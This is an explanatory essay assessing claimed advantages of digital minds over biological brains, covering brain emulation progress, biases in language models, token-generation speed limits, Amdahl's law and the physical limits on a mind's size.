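# The Advantages Digital Minds Are Said to Have over Biological Brains

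## The claimed advantages and how to test them

A digital mind is a system that does cognitive work, such as reasoning or planning, as software on a digital computer, whether or not it is conscious. The term covers today's language models as well as hypothetical systems, including software copies of human brains.

For decades, writers on artificial intelligence have argued that a digital mind would have advantages over a biological brain simply because of its hardware. A computer's parts switch faster than neurons fire, and the machine needs no sleep. Engineers can add more parts, copy the data they hold exactly, and change it at will. Brains' main strengths are that they keep learning throughout life and use little energy.

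Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, counted as an advantage anything that gives digital minds more "optimization power", a general ability to achieve goals. Sotala worried that minds with goals unlike ours might gain more of this power than humanity has. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, concludes from a similar list that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least where many systems work together. Whether the lists justify this worry and this conclusion depends on what each item claims and which sort of machine it describes.

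### How brains and neural networks work

A neuron adds up electrical input from other neurons until its voltage crosses a threshold, then sends a brief pulse, called a spike, down its output fibre, the axon. At the far end, the spike reaches a synapse, a junction with another neuron, and pushes that neuron towards or away from its own threshold. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and the neocortex, its folded outer layer, has about 164 trillion synapses. Neurons in the neocortex usually fire infrequently. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives typical baseline rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes a second. When a brain learns, many of its synapses grow stronger or weaker.

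An artificial neural network keeps the outline of this and drops most of the biology. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. The weights hold what the network has learned. To train it, engineers run it on an example and score the error as a single number, the loss. A program then computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Each weight then moves a small step the other way:

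new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient for that weight)

With a gradient of 0.5 and a step size of 0.01, a weight falls by 0.005. Training repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

A language model's training examples are text, split into tokens that are on average slightly shorter than an English word. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the network learns to predict the next token across a large share of what people have written. It is then fine-tuned, which means trained further on a smaller set of data, such as examples of helpful answers. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. Running the finished model is called inference, and each running copy is an instance. Thousands of instances can share one set of weights. An instance works from its context window, the text it can take into account at once, and whatever it picks up there is lost when the session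 ends unless it is saved. A brain, by contrast, learns and is used at the same time, in the same tissue.

### Three kinds of digital mind

Sotala divided digital minds into two kinds. An upload, or brain emulation, would copy the structure and workings of a particular brain into software. An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, might instead be based on principles from computer science and have little or no resemblance to the human psyche. Its builders could make it easy to understand and modify.

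Trained neural networks need a category of their own, between brain emulations and machines designed from scratch. Nobody copied a language model from a brain or designed its knowledge. Engineers wrote a training program, which set billions of weights using text that came almost entirely from human beings, and researchers are still working out what those weights mean. In a machine designed from scratch, such as a pocket calculator or an older chess program, the makers wrote the working parts by hand and knew what each was for. No system with general ability has been built that way.

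Which advantages apply depends on the kind of digital mind, a distinction the published lists don't make. Every kind can be copied exactly, because any software can. Easy editing is most plausible for a machine whose design someone understands. Swapping memories as data files requires a common format, and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose list is the best known, conceded that the first brain emulations would not have one.

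### Where brain emulation stands

Much of the older writing on digital minds was written with emulations in mind, and Sotala cited a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom that suggested they might be feasible by mid-century. Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the roadmap's distinction between a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, and an emulation, which matches them by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of detail. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

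They also require an emulation to have, at minimum, a complete and verified connectome (the map of which neurons connect to which), diverse cell types, connections that grow and disappear with experience, and the chemical signals that change how whole circuits behave. Nobody has emulated any animal by that standard. Nobody has even recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, recordings have captured roughly half.

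Mapping has gone better than recording. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, which has about 166,000 neurons and is the largest brain map so far. The largest volume of human brain mapped in enough detail to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the brain. The first release of that human map included 104 fully checked neurons out of some 16,000 cells, and the checking took experts more than three and a half hours per neuron. At that rate, checking all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take one person working full time about 150 million years. AI tools have since cut the main error rates by a factor of ten or more, so nobody would check a whole brain that way, but researchers are still very far from mapping one.

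Even a perfect connectome gives only the number of synapses between two neurons and omits their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of the cells (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Modellers guess these values, borrow them from other studies or fit them until the model produces the desired behaviour. Fitting can produce that behaviour even with the wrong wiring. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and showed a virtual fly body walking under the control of a model built on the fly connectome. Two weeks later Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly body and trained the combination by trial and error until it walked too. Walking is therefore poor evidence that a model reproduces a fly's brain. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu,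 agrees that the company's model is "not a full blown copy of a fly" (The Transmitter, *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*), and Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes it as a work in progress.

Existing human-scale brain simulations are tests of what supercomputers can handle. The most ambitious one that Zanichelli and colleagues describe had 86 billion simple model neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, less than a third of the number in the neocortex alone. Its builders estimated the wiring from brain scans because no map of it exists. On a cluster of about 14,000 graphics processors, it ran 65 to 119 times slower than a living brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) covers a newer plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years,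 though doubts remain about the plan's usefulness and feasibility. A model that learned only to match such data would still be a simulation in the strict sense.

So when a list promises something for brain emulations, there is no working system to check it against. For trained networks there are plenty.

### The published lists

Sotala's survey groups the advantages under hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and human handicaps. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists five hardware advantages and five software advantages, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces that list in full. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages and include only properties that grow with more computing power.

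| What is at stake | Sotala (2012) | Bostrom (2014) | Genewein and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of thought | Superior serial power | Speed of computational elements; internal communication speed | Internal processing speed |
| Size | Increased parallel power | Number of computational elements | Internal processing speed (its parallel part) |
| Memory | Increased memory | Storage capacity | Working memory capacity and memorization |
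| Exchange with the outside | Superior communication | Sensors (part of a mixed item) | Input/output speed |
| Fatigue, wear and lifespan | Modifiable motivation systems | Reliability and lifespan (same mixed item) | Substrate independence |
| Copying | Copyability | Duplicability | Lossless replication |
| Sharing what one copy learns | Transfer of skills | Memory sharing | High-bandwidth sharing of experiences |
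| Editing | Improving algorithms; designing new mental modules | Editability; new modules, modalities and algorithms | None |
| Shared goals | Perfect co-operation | Goal coordination | None |
| Freedom from human biases | Three items under "human handicaps" | None | None |

The items in each row match only approximately. For example, substrate independence and Sotala's item on motivation both concern keeping a mind at work, but substrate independence means that an AI can move to a new computer when the old one fails, while Sotala's item is about minds that never get bored or burn out.

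Speed, memory, copying and sharing appear on every list. Genewein and colleagues derive much of this from the fact that people have an AI's full description, its code. Any sufficiently powerful computer can therefore run the AI faster or slower, or pause it for a year, and an operator can copy its memory along with its program. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but the full description of a trained network is a very long list of numbers, and a person can have all of them without knowing which to change to improve the system's judgment. Sotala recognized this difficulty early, noting that nearly every item on the 2012 list, apart from hardware and copying, depends on minds being easy enough to modify.

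Editing and shared goals are missing from the 2026 list largely because of its entry rule, since adding processors does not make a mind easier to edit. Genewein and colleagues still use both ideas elsewhere in the same work, where they treat self-improvement as one route to superintelligence and imagine collectives of AI systems with extreme internal cooperation.

### What became of freedom from bias

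By 2014, freedom from human biases was no longer among the listed advantages, and no later item replaces it. Sotala had devoted a quarter of the scheme to it. Some human errors come from mental shortcuts. For example, people asked how much a company will have grown in five years tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has been growing so far. Other errors come from treating every mind as if it were human, or from favouring beliefs that win allies, whether or not they are true. Sotala argued that an upload might edit out such habits and that an AGI might never have them. There was some evidence that limited computing capacity partly causes these biases, since people who score higher on general intelligence tend to show less overconfidence and hindsight bias.

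The claim that digital minds could avoid human biases is strongest for a machine designed from scratch. An emulation would start with all the biases of the person it copied, and a language model could pick up biases from the human-written text it learns from. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested where language models' biases come from. The researchers first fine-tuned the same pretrained models on the same data with different random seeds, to see how much of the variation in 32 biases was due to chance. They then compared models' overall bias patterns to separate the effect of pretraining from that of the fine-tuning data. They found that the biases originate in pretraining and that fine-tuning shifts them.

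Language models are more prone to some biases than to others. One test uses the conjunction rule of probability, which says that two things together can never be more likely than one of them alone. Anyone who rates "an earthquake and a flood" as more likely than "a flood" has broken it. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, broke the rule less often than people did, in 18.8 percent of judgments compared with 58.5 percent.

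Anchoring looks worse for the models. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) defines it as relying too much on the first number one sees, even an arbitrary one. Some researchers have found less of it in larger models and in those trained to reason at length. Others found that it persisted in stronger GPT models even when they were instructed to ignore the anchor.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested six biases in seven models. Anchoring ran in the same direction as in humans. Four of the other five ran in the opposite direction in every model, most strongly framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented as a gain or as a loss. A model that overcorrects for framing has a different bias from the human one, and an auditor checking only for human errors could easily miss it. Sotala claimed that a mind without human biases would reason more reliably,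 but replacing those biases with opposite ones does not provide that advantage.

### Testing a claim

The human-scale brain simulation shows why it matters whether an advantage belongs to the parts or to the whole. Its processors ran at more than a billion cycles a second, while neurons fire a few times a second, or a few hundred at most. Yet the simulation ran at least 65 times slower than a brain. A component advantage, such as faster switching, may or may not produce a system advantage, such as finishing a piece of thinking sooner. Bostrom's hardware items mostly compare parts, whereas Sotala defines an advantage as more power to achieve goals, which applies to whole minds. Inferring an advantage for the whole from advantages in the parts is a further step, which the philosopher John Danaher has examined in an analysis of Sotala's list.

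Another test is whether anyone has shown the advantage in a working system. It also matters whether that system was an emulation, a trained network or a designed machine, because a result for one kind is often weak evidence about the others, as the case of bias shows.

The last thing to check is whether an advantage requires more energy or hardware, reduces accuracy, or has some less obvious drawback. Genewein and colleagues grant that analogue computation, which works with continuous physical quantities as brains largely do, could in principle use less energy than digital computation. The neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has built a wider argument on this contrast. Genewein and colleagues also report Neil Lawrence's suggestion that slow speech helps people think. In his view, humans have to form compact models of the world and of each other because they can take in and give out so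 little information, and a machine that reads and writes much faster may have less need to.

The answers lead to one of four grades:

- Established: working systems show the advantage, or physics guarantees it.
- Conditional: the claim is true, but only under conditions that one can state.
- Speculative: nobody has shown it yet, though nothing known rules it out.
- Overstated: the claim is stronger than the evidence allows.

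The same claim can be graded differently for different kinds of mind. For example, the claim that digital minds are free from human biases is overstated for language models and speculative for a general intelligence designed from scratch, since none exists to test.

A pocket calculator is a simple example. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers on paper takes 64 single-digit products and a lot of adding, which might take a careful person five minutes. The calculator's circuit needs a small fraction of a second, but someone has to press 18 keys. At two keys a second, that takes nine seconds, so the whole job is about 33 times faster than on paper. A circuit a million times faster would barely shorten the job, because the typing would still take nine seconds. The calculator is cheap and uses very little energy, but it lacks a person's breadth, since it does only arithmetic and cannot pick the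 numbers that need multiplying.

It is established that electronic circuits do arithmetic faster than people, but the claim that digital minds do is conditional. An emulated bookkeeper would work through long multiplication just as the original did, at the speed of the emulation, however many multiplications the computer was doing to simulate the neurons. A language model generates its answer token by token from its weights, and the dependable way for it to get a long product exactly right is to pass the numbers to a calculator program. A person with a calculator can do the same, but has to spend time typing the numbers. Wiring a calculator circuit into an emulated brain, so that products came to mind as readily as colours do, is speculative. The idea that fast arithmetic makes a good mathematician is overstated, since pocket calculators have been faster at arithmetic than every living mathematician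 since the 1970s and have not proved any theorems.

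## How fast a digital mind can think

Speed comes first on Bostrom's list of hardware advantages. In the excerpt that AI Impacts reproduces, he compares a neuron's top firing rate, about 200 spikes a second, with an ordinary processor's two billion cycles a second (2 GHz), which is ten million times faster. If thought sped up by the same ratio, a digital mind could do a year's thinking in about three seconds.

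No machine comes close to a ten-million-fold speed advantage. The fastest language models write several hundred times faster than people speak, and how much sooner they finish a whole job depends mostly on the job. Simple arithmetic can show why most of that advantage is lost inside the computer. Much of the rest is lost while the machine waits for something other than its own thinking.

### Why the ratio does not carry over

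Bostrom also uses the firing rate to argue that brains must compute in parallel. At 200 spikes a second, spikes are 5 milliseconds apart. If every step of a computation has to wait for a spike from the step before, a brain can fit at most 200 steps into a second, and delays along axons and across synapses lower the number further. Bostrom estimates that nothing a brain does in under a second takes much more than a hundred steps in sequence, and perhaps only a few dozen. People can recognize an object in about half a second only because huge numbers of neurons work on each step at once.

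The brain's slowness at sequential steps is a real weakness, because some calculations can't be split into parts that run side by side. To follow a planet's orbit, for example, you have to calculate each position from the one before. A processor can do a billion such steps in seconds. At a hundred steps a second, a brain would need about four months, even if it made no mistakes. Bostrom argues that many of the most important algorithms are hard to split up, and that a mind that combined them with brain-like pattern recognition would do many tasks far more efficiently. People and language models can already get some of this benefit by writing a program and running it.

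The ten-million ratio is misleading because a processor cycle and a neuron's spike involve very different amounts of work. A simple processor core might add or multiply one pair of numbers in a cycle, while a neuron combines signals from thousands of synapses in one step, and billions of other neurons can be doing the same at the same time.

A language model that uses 100 billion weights to produce each token needs about 200 billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. A single 2 GHz core doing one operation per cycle would take 100 seconds to produce a token and half an hour to produce a short sentence. AI chips are faster because, like brains, they do a huge number of operations at once. But they have far fewer arithmetic units than a brain has synapses, so each unit has to do the work of many synapses in turn, which uses up most of its speed advantage.

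Some of the work must also happen in order, because a language model's units sit in layers and each layer uses the output of the one below. The largest model in Meta's Llama 3 family has 126 layers, so producing one token takes very roughly as many sequential steps as Bostrom says a brain can perform in a second.

### One token at a time

Patel and Singh (2026) explain in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that language models read and write differently. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt together in a single pass because they are available from the start. When it writes, each new token depends on the ones before it, so the model produces one token, adds it to the text and runs the whole network again to get the next.

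For every token it writes, the chip has to fetch the model's active weights from memory. (Many large models use only part of their weights for any one token, and the active weights are that part.) The chip uses each weight once, then has to fetch it again for the next token. Its arithmetic units spend most of that time idle. The rate at which memory can deliver data, the bandwidth, therefore sets a ceiling:

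tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the active weights

With 100 billion active weights at one byte each, the chip has to move 100 gigabytes from memory per token. A current high-end chip has a memory bandwidth of about 8 terabytes a second, which allows 80 tokens a second. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study of speed limits by Nvidia researchers, assumes 4 terabytes a second of bandwidth and 2,250 trillion operations a second for one piece of silicon in such a chip. Two pieces together could do the arithmetic for 22,500 tokens a second, nearly 300 times what the memory bandwidth allows.

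Spreading the weights over more chips raises the speed because each chip has less to fetch. With 64 chips, the ceiling rises to about 5,000 tokens a second, or 0.2 milliseconds per token. But the chips have to combine their partial results before the next layer can start. If this communication adds 1 millisecond per token, each token takes 1.2 milliseconds and the rate drops to about 840 a second, so 64 times the hardware gives only about ten times the speed. Even with infinitely fast memory, communication would limit the rate to 1,000 tokens a second.

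Davies and colleagues calculated the same effect for real models. Their formula takes the time for arithmetic or memory access, whichever is longer, and adds the time spent waiting for other chips. For the largest Llama 3 model, it gives 86 tokens a second on 8 chips, 290 on 32 and 776 on 128. They assume that the chips synchronize three times per layer and that each exchange takes 1.5 microseconds in the larger systems. Over the model's 126 layers, these exchanges add up to 0.57 milliseconds, nearly half the time per token on 128 chips. They conclude that hardware can readily pass 2,000 tokens a second for a single user, but that 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter contexts or new algorithms.

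Actual speeds can fall well below these ceilings. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), small models of 7 to 8 billion weights, writing for one user at a time, reached about 81 percent of peak bandwidth on Nvidia's L4 chip but only 27 percent on the much faster H100. Results for such small models may not carry over to one with 100 billion active weights, but they suggest that 80 tokens a second is optimistic.

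A long text slows the writing because the chip must also reread a stored record of everything in the context window. For an older Llama model with 13.4 gigabytes of weights, Patel and Singh put this record at 68.7 gigabytes when the text reaches 128,000 tokens. Newer designs store it more compactly. Davies and colleagues calculate that a 70-billion-weight model on 8 chips slows only from 486 to 378 tokens a second as its context grows from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

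A brain emulation would run into similar limits. The human-scale simulation that ran at least 65 times slower than life used very simple neurons, and an emulation would need much more detail. The 2008 roadmap that Sotala cites estimated that running one in real time would take between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second. This would require between about 220 and two billion of the chips in the example, and running ten times faster than life would require ten times as many.

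Communication between chips would probably limit the speed-up before the supply of chips did. If the simulated neurons have to exchange spikes once per simulated millisecond, then at a thousand times biological speed the whole machine would have to complete each exchange within a microsecond. That is less than the 1.5 microseconds that Davies and colleagues assume for only a few dozen chips.

### The fastest models and the price of speed

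An English narrator speaks about 160 words a minute, which is roughly 3 tokens a second. Even the single chip in the example, at 80 tokens a second, would generate text more than 25 times faster.

The fastest systems avoid most of the fetching by keeping the weights on the chip. An ordinary chip can hold only about 100 megabytes. As *WaferLLM* (2025) explains, manufacturers can make one chip out of a whole silicon wafer, the disc from which they normally cut many chips. Such a chip holds tens of gigabytes and moves data at tens of petabytes a second, thousands of times the rate of ordinary external memory.

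Cerebras makes chips of this kind. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company began running GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading model, at up to 750 tokens a second. That is about 250 times the pace of speech and 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Cerebras has since run Kimi K3, a Chinese model of about three trillion weights, even faster. *Cerebras Deploys Trillion-Parameter AI Models* (SnipVote, 2026), a machine-written digest of a company post, reports speeds of 1,000 to more than 2,000 tokens a second on 59 wafers, with each hop from one wafer to the next taking 2 microseconds. The hops add up to about 0.12 milliseconds per token, which is nearly a quarter of the time each token takes at 2,000 tokens a second.

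Another approach is to draft many tokens at once and then refine them, rather than write them strictly in order. Mercury 2, which works this way, was the fastest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* in July 2026, at 939 tokens a second. However, none of the four fastest models was among the most capable. Smaller models run faster on the same hardware, and until the special chips arrived, most users had to choose between speed and ability.

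Customers can now pay more for faster output. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, costs $40 per million output tokens at the standard speed, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. Customers who are willing to wait pay $20. Fast mode costs twice the standard price, and the Ultrafast tier costs $120. In March 2027 the Ultrafast price will rise to $240, twelve times the price for customers who wait. For the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI advertises up to 2.5 times the speed in *Fast mode for API Customers*.

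The premium reflects the output a provider gives up to serve one user faster. A chip that has fetched a weight can use it for many users' tokens in almost no extra time. Davies and colleagues calculate that 128 chips running the largest Llama model could write a total of 337,000 tokens a second for about 12,000 users, or 28 each. The same chips could write 776 tokens a second for a single user, less than 1 percent of that total.

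### Do people think faster than they talk?

Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human thought is not much faster than speech. They estimate that almost every kind of human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. If thought were much faster, comparing a digital mind's writing speed with human speech would be unfair.

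The simplest example is typing. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. This predictability helps the typist, who slows down sharply when the letters are random.

Finger speed might be the limit, so Zheng and Meister also looked for tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. One record holder memorized a scramble worth 65 bits in about 5.5 seconds, or just under 12 bits a second. A champion who memorized the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds reached about 18 bits a second. Even pure imagination seems slow. In Twenty Questions, a player takes a few seconds to think of one thing out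 of perhaps a million, which is 20 bits.

The figure is rough. The estimates in Zheng and Meister's table range from about 5 bits a second for memorizing binary digits to as many as 50 for recognizing objects, with speech at 39. These differences matter little to their main point, that the senses take in about a billion bits a second.

Much of the disagreement is about what to count as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains the rule that only differences that change the outcome of the task add information, so pressing the right key a little harder adds none. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepts the case for conscious tasks as "airtight" but points out that unconscious processes such as walking could run at much higher rates.

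Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that describing the posture of 14 groups of joints, with ten positions each, ten times a second, takes about 465 bits a second. That figure assumes that the joints move independently and that earlier positions don't help predict later ones. Real movement is repetitive, so discounting predictable strides, as Zheng and Meister discount predictable letters, would lower the figure, though nobody has shown that it would fall to 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister's reply on unconscious processing doesn't refute Sauerbrei's point about movement, because it deals mainly with perception and learning. They calculate, for example, that kittens raised among vertical stripes absorbed only about two bits from the experience.

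A more awkward problem for comparing people with machines is that the measure counts only choices, not the work behind them. A chess player who thinks for twenty minutes and picks one of 32 legal moves has produced 5 bits, at 0.004 bits a second. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning at 750 tokens a second before choosing one of four answers takes 13 seconds to produce 2 bits. That is 0.15 bits a second, which is slower than a typist. Counted as typing, the same text comes to about 3,000 bits a second. The measure is useful for estimating how fast a mind exchanges information with the world, but not for determining how fast it thinks.

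Zheng and Meister's work weakens the argument from clock rates in another way. A single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second, can carry about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person's behaviour, so slow neurons can't fully explain why people think slowly. Zheng and Meister attribute much of the slowness to people pursuing one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, though a player who could weigh them all at once would have a huge advantage. No one yet knows why brains work this way. A faithful emulation would still pursue one line of thought at a time at any clock speed, whereas other programs can examine many moves in parallel.

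### Reading, writing and finishing

Language models are furthest ahead of people in reading. A 100,000-word book is about 130,000 tokens. At Zheng and Meister's reading rates of roughly 340 to 540 words a minute, a person needs three to five hours to read it. The chip in the example could do the arithmetic for the same book in about six seconds, at best. Genewein and colleagues note that current models take in several books within seconds.

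Writing that many words takes longer. A model would need 27 minutes at 80 tokens a second, or 3 minutes at 750, while a person dictating without a pause would need 12 hours. Books almost always take longer than that to write, because authors spend most of their time on research, rewriting and waiting for other people. A model that reasons at length before answering also takes longer, because it generates far more text than appears in its answer.

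When a model writes faster, the time it takes to finish a job doesn't fall in the same proportion. Cerebras ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Sol took 11 hours and 11 minutes, and Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. Sol wrote about 11 times faster but finished only 7 times sooner. If both models had written the same amount, this gap would mean that Fable 5 spent about 6 percent of its run on things other than writing. But they are different models, so part of the gap may come from how much each one wrote. On GDP-Val, a test of professional office work, Er compares only two versions of Sol, and the Ultrafast version finished 5.6 times sooner than the standard one. A model can also save time by writing less, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes both new models as getting better results on demanding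 tasks with fewer tokens.

A formula from 1967, Amdahl's law, covers all such cases. Gene Amdahl worked it out for computers with several processors, but it applies whenever part of a job speeds up and the rest doesn't. If a fraction *f* of the job becomes *n* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

If 90 percent of a job becomes 10 times faster, the whole job becomes 5.3 times faster. If that 90 percent becomes 100 times faster, the whole job becomes 9.2 times faster. The whole job can never become 10 times faster, however fast that 90 percent gets.

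In a hypothetical biology project that takes 100 weeks, researchers spend 60 weeks reading, planning, analysing and writing, and 40 waiting for cells to grow, for instrument time and for deliveries. If a digital mind took over the thinking but the laboratory stayed the same, the project would still involve 40 weeks of waiting.

| Speed of thinking | Time spent thinking | Time spent waiting | Whole project | Overall speed-up |
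|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60 weeks | 40 weeks | 100 weeks | 1 |
| 10 times faster | 6 weeks | 40 weeks | 46 weeks | 2.2 |
| 250 times faster | less than 2 days | 40 weeks | 40.2 weeks | 2.5 |
| 10 million times faster | less than 4 seconds | 40 weeks | 40 weeks | 2.5 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the first tenfold increase in speed. At 250 times human speed, less than two days of thinking remain, so growing the laboratory's cells a week sooner would save more time than any further increase in the computer's speed.

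One objection is that the 40 weeks are not fixed. John Gustafson made a similar reply to Amdahl in 1988. As Sotala summarizes it, people who get more processors usually take on bigger problems, and most of the growth is in the part that can be split up. A researcher with almost unlimited thinking time could learn more from each result, design experiments that answer several questions at once, or replace some experiments with calculation. If better planning cut the waiting from 40 weeks to 10, the project would go ten times faster. The objection seems right, and it makes the table a poor guide to what a very fast mind might achieve over many years. But the gain would depend on how good the planning was and how many experiments the laboratory could run side by side.

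Some work involves almost no waiting. Programmers test their code on a computer, and mathematicians can check a proof on one. Genewein and colleagues mention that Bun, a software project of about 500,000 lines, was moved from one programming language to another in under two weeks. In work like this, *f* is close to 1, and faster thinking translates almost directly into earlier results. Speed also matters a great deal in contests, where being slightly too late can mean losing. Zheng and Meister note that programs are allowed to play people at the strategy game StarCraft only if their rate of action is limited to one that humans can sustain.

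Waiting also affects the boldest claim about speed, the "speed explosion" that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. Chalmers (2010) sets out the argument in *The Singularity*. It assumes that computers double in speed every two years and that human-level digital minds take over designing them. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so the speed would be infinite after four years. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite speed but thinks the argument gives some reason to expect speeds far beyond human ones.

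Sotala adds that the time it takes to build the computers could stall the process. If manufacturing takes six months per generation, however fast the designers think, the first doubling takes two and a half years and the second takes one and a half. After four years, the machines are four times faster instead of infinitely fast. Later doublings take closer and closer to six months each, which would still be remarkable growth, but manufacturing time would limit it.

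Chalmers also treats speed and intelligence as separate, so on his view a mind that is only made faster does not become more intelligent. It would reach the same wrong answers sooner, but it would also have more time to check them.

Trained networks are known to read and write text much faster than people. Whether they also finish whole tasks sooner depends on how well they can do the work and how much of it has to wait for the outside world. The idea that an emulation could think faster than the person it copies is speculative. The claim that digital minds will think ten million times faster because their parts switch ten million times faster is overstated.

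## How large a digital mind can grow

The next two hardware advantages Bostrom lists concern size. He argues that slow nerve signals limit how big a brain can be and still work as a single unit, and that computer hardware can grow up to very high physical limits. A human brain has a volume of about 1.3 litres, while the computers that train language models fill buildings.

A language model can have far fewer connections than a human brain, even if it runs in a large data center. Kimi K3 has three trillion weights, which is a lot for a language model, but a human neocortex has about 55 times as many synapses. Weights and synapses aren't equivalent, so we can't infer much about ability from this comparison.

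### What limits a brain

The size of the birth canal and the energy that brain tissue uses limit how large a human brain can grow. Bostrom adds that larger brains may be harder to cool and may take longer to develop. But a sperm whale's brain is about five times the size of a human's, so brains can evolve past these limits in a big enough body.

Wiring is a harder problem. If every neuron kept a direct connection to the same share of the others, doubling the number of neurons would quadruple the number of connections. If each neuron connected to a smaller share instead, signals would have to pass through more neurons on the way. According to *Scaling in Colloidal and Biological Networks*, as brains get bigger, the number and length of axons grow faster than the number of neurons, and the typical path between two neurons has more steps. White matter, which consists mostly of long-distance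 axons, therefore takes up a growing share of the brain.

Long axons also delay signals. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but they take up more room and push neurons farther apart. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* calculates that one thickness of local wiring minimizes delay. Beyond it, the added distance outweighs the gain in speed.

Researchers disagree about how well large brains compensate for the longer distances their signals travel. *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* argues that long-distance delays must grow with the brain, because axons don't thicken in proportion. Yet many brain rhythms have similar frequencies in small and large animals, which suggests that thicker and better insulated axons make up for the distance. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* reports that long-range axons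 are only slightly thicker on average in larger brains, and that most of the increase comes from the thickest 5 percent. This may reconcile the findings, because a few fast connections could keep distant regions synchronized even as delays grow in most of the others.

### How far signals can travel

Bostrom puts a number on the problem by requiring that a signal can travel between any two parts of a mind and back within 10 milliseconds. The greatest possible width is then

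width = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The fastest axons carry signals at about 120 metres a second, so if signals must cross a brain within 5 milliseconds, it can be at most 0.6 metres wide. A sphere of that width has a volume of 0.11 cubic metres, enough for more than 80 human brains. Signals travelling at the speed of light in a vacuum would allow a width of 1,500 kilometres. Light travels at about two-thirds of that speed in optical fibre, which reduces the limit to 1,000 kilometres and gives a volume of about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> cubic metres. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom gives a slightly higher figure of 6.1 × 10<sup>17</sup> cubic metres, which he compares to the size of a dwarf planet.

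The calculation favours brains, because most axons carry signals much more slowly than 120 metres a second. At 10 metres a second, the limit is 5 centimetres, which is smaller than a human brain.

A signal in optical fibre can travel 1,000 kilometres and back in ten milliseconds. That is a short time for a brain, but a 2 GHz processor completes 20 million cycles in it. A mind that works a thousand times faster than a brain would need its signals back a thousand times sooner, which reduces the maximum distance from 1,000 kilometres to one. If the round trip can take only 1.5 microseconds, the maximum is 150 metres. A single machine therefore has to trade speed against size, although Bostrom lists them as separate advantages.

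Heat also limits size. A solid ball of chips ten times as wide would produce a thousand times as much heat but have only a hundred times as much surface to lose it through. The calculation gives the greatest width that signal delay allows, and a real machine would reach other limits long before it was the size of a dwarf planet.

### Can computers grow without limit?

One of those limits is the electricity supply. In *Inside Prometheus*, Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) describe the cluster behind Meta's Muse models as gigawatt-scale, so it needs about as much power as a large power station produces. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that the biggest clusters are outgrowing single data centres. Companies can find more power by building at several sites, but then the chips have to work together over long distances.

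How much this matters depends on how the work is divided. Suppose a unit in a network adds up 1,000 weighted inputs, and four chips each hold 250 of the weights. Each chip can add up only its own 250 weighted inputs, so at every layer the chips have to combine their partial sums before they can start the next layer.

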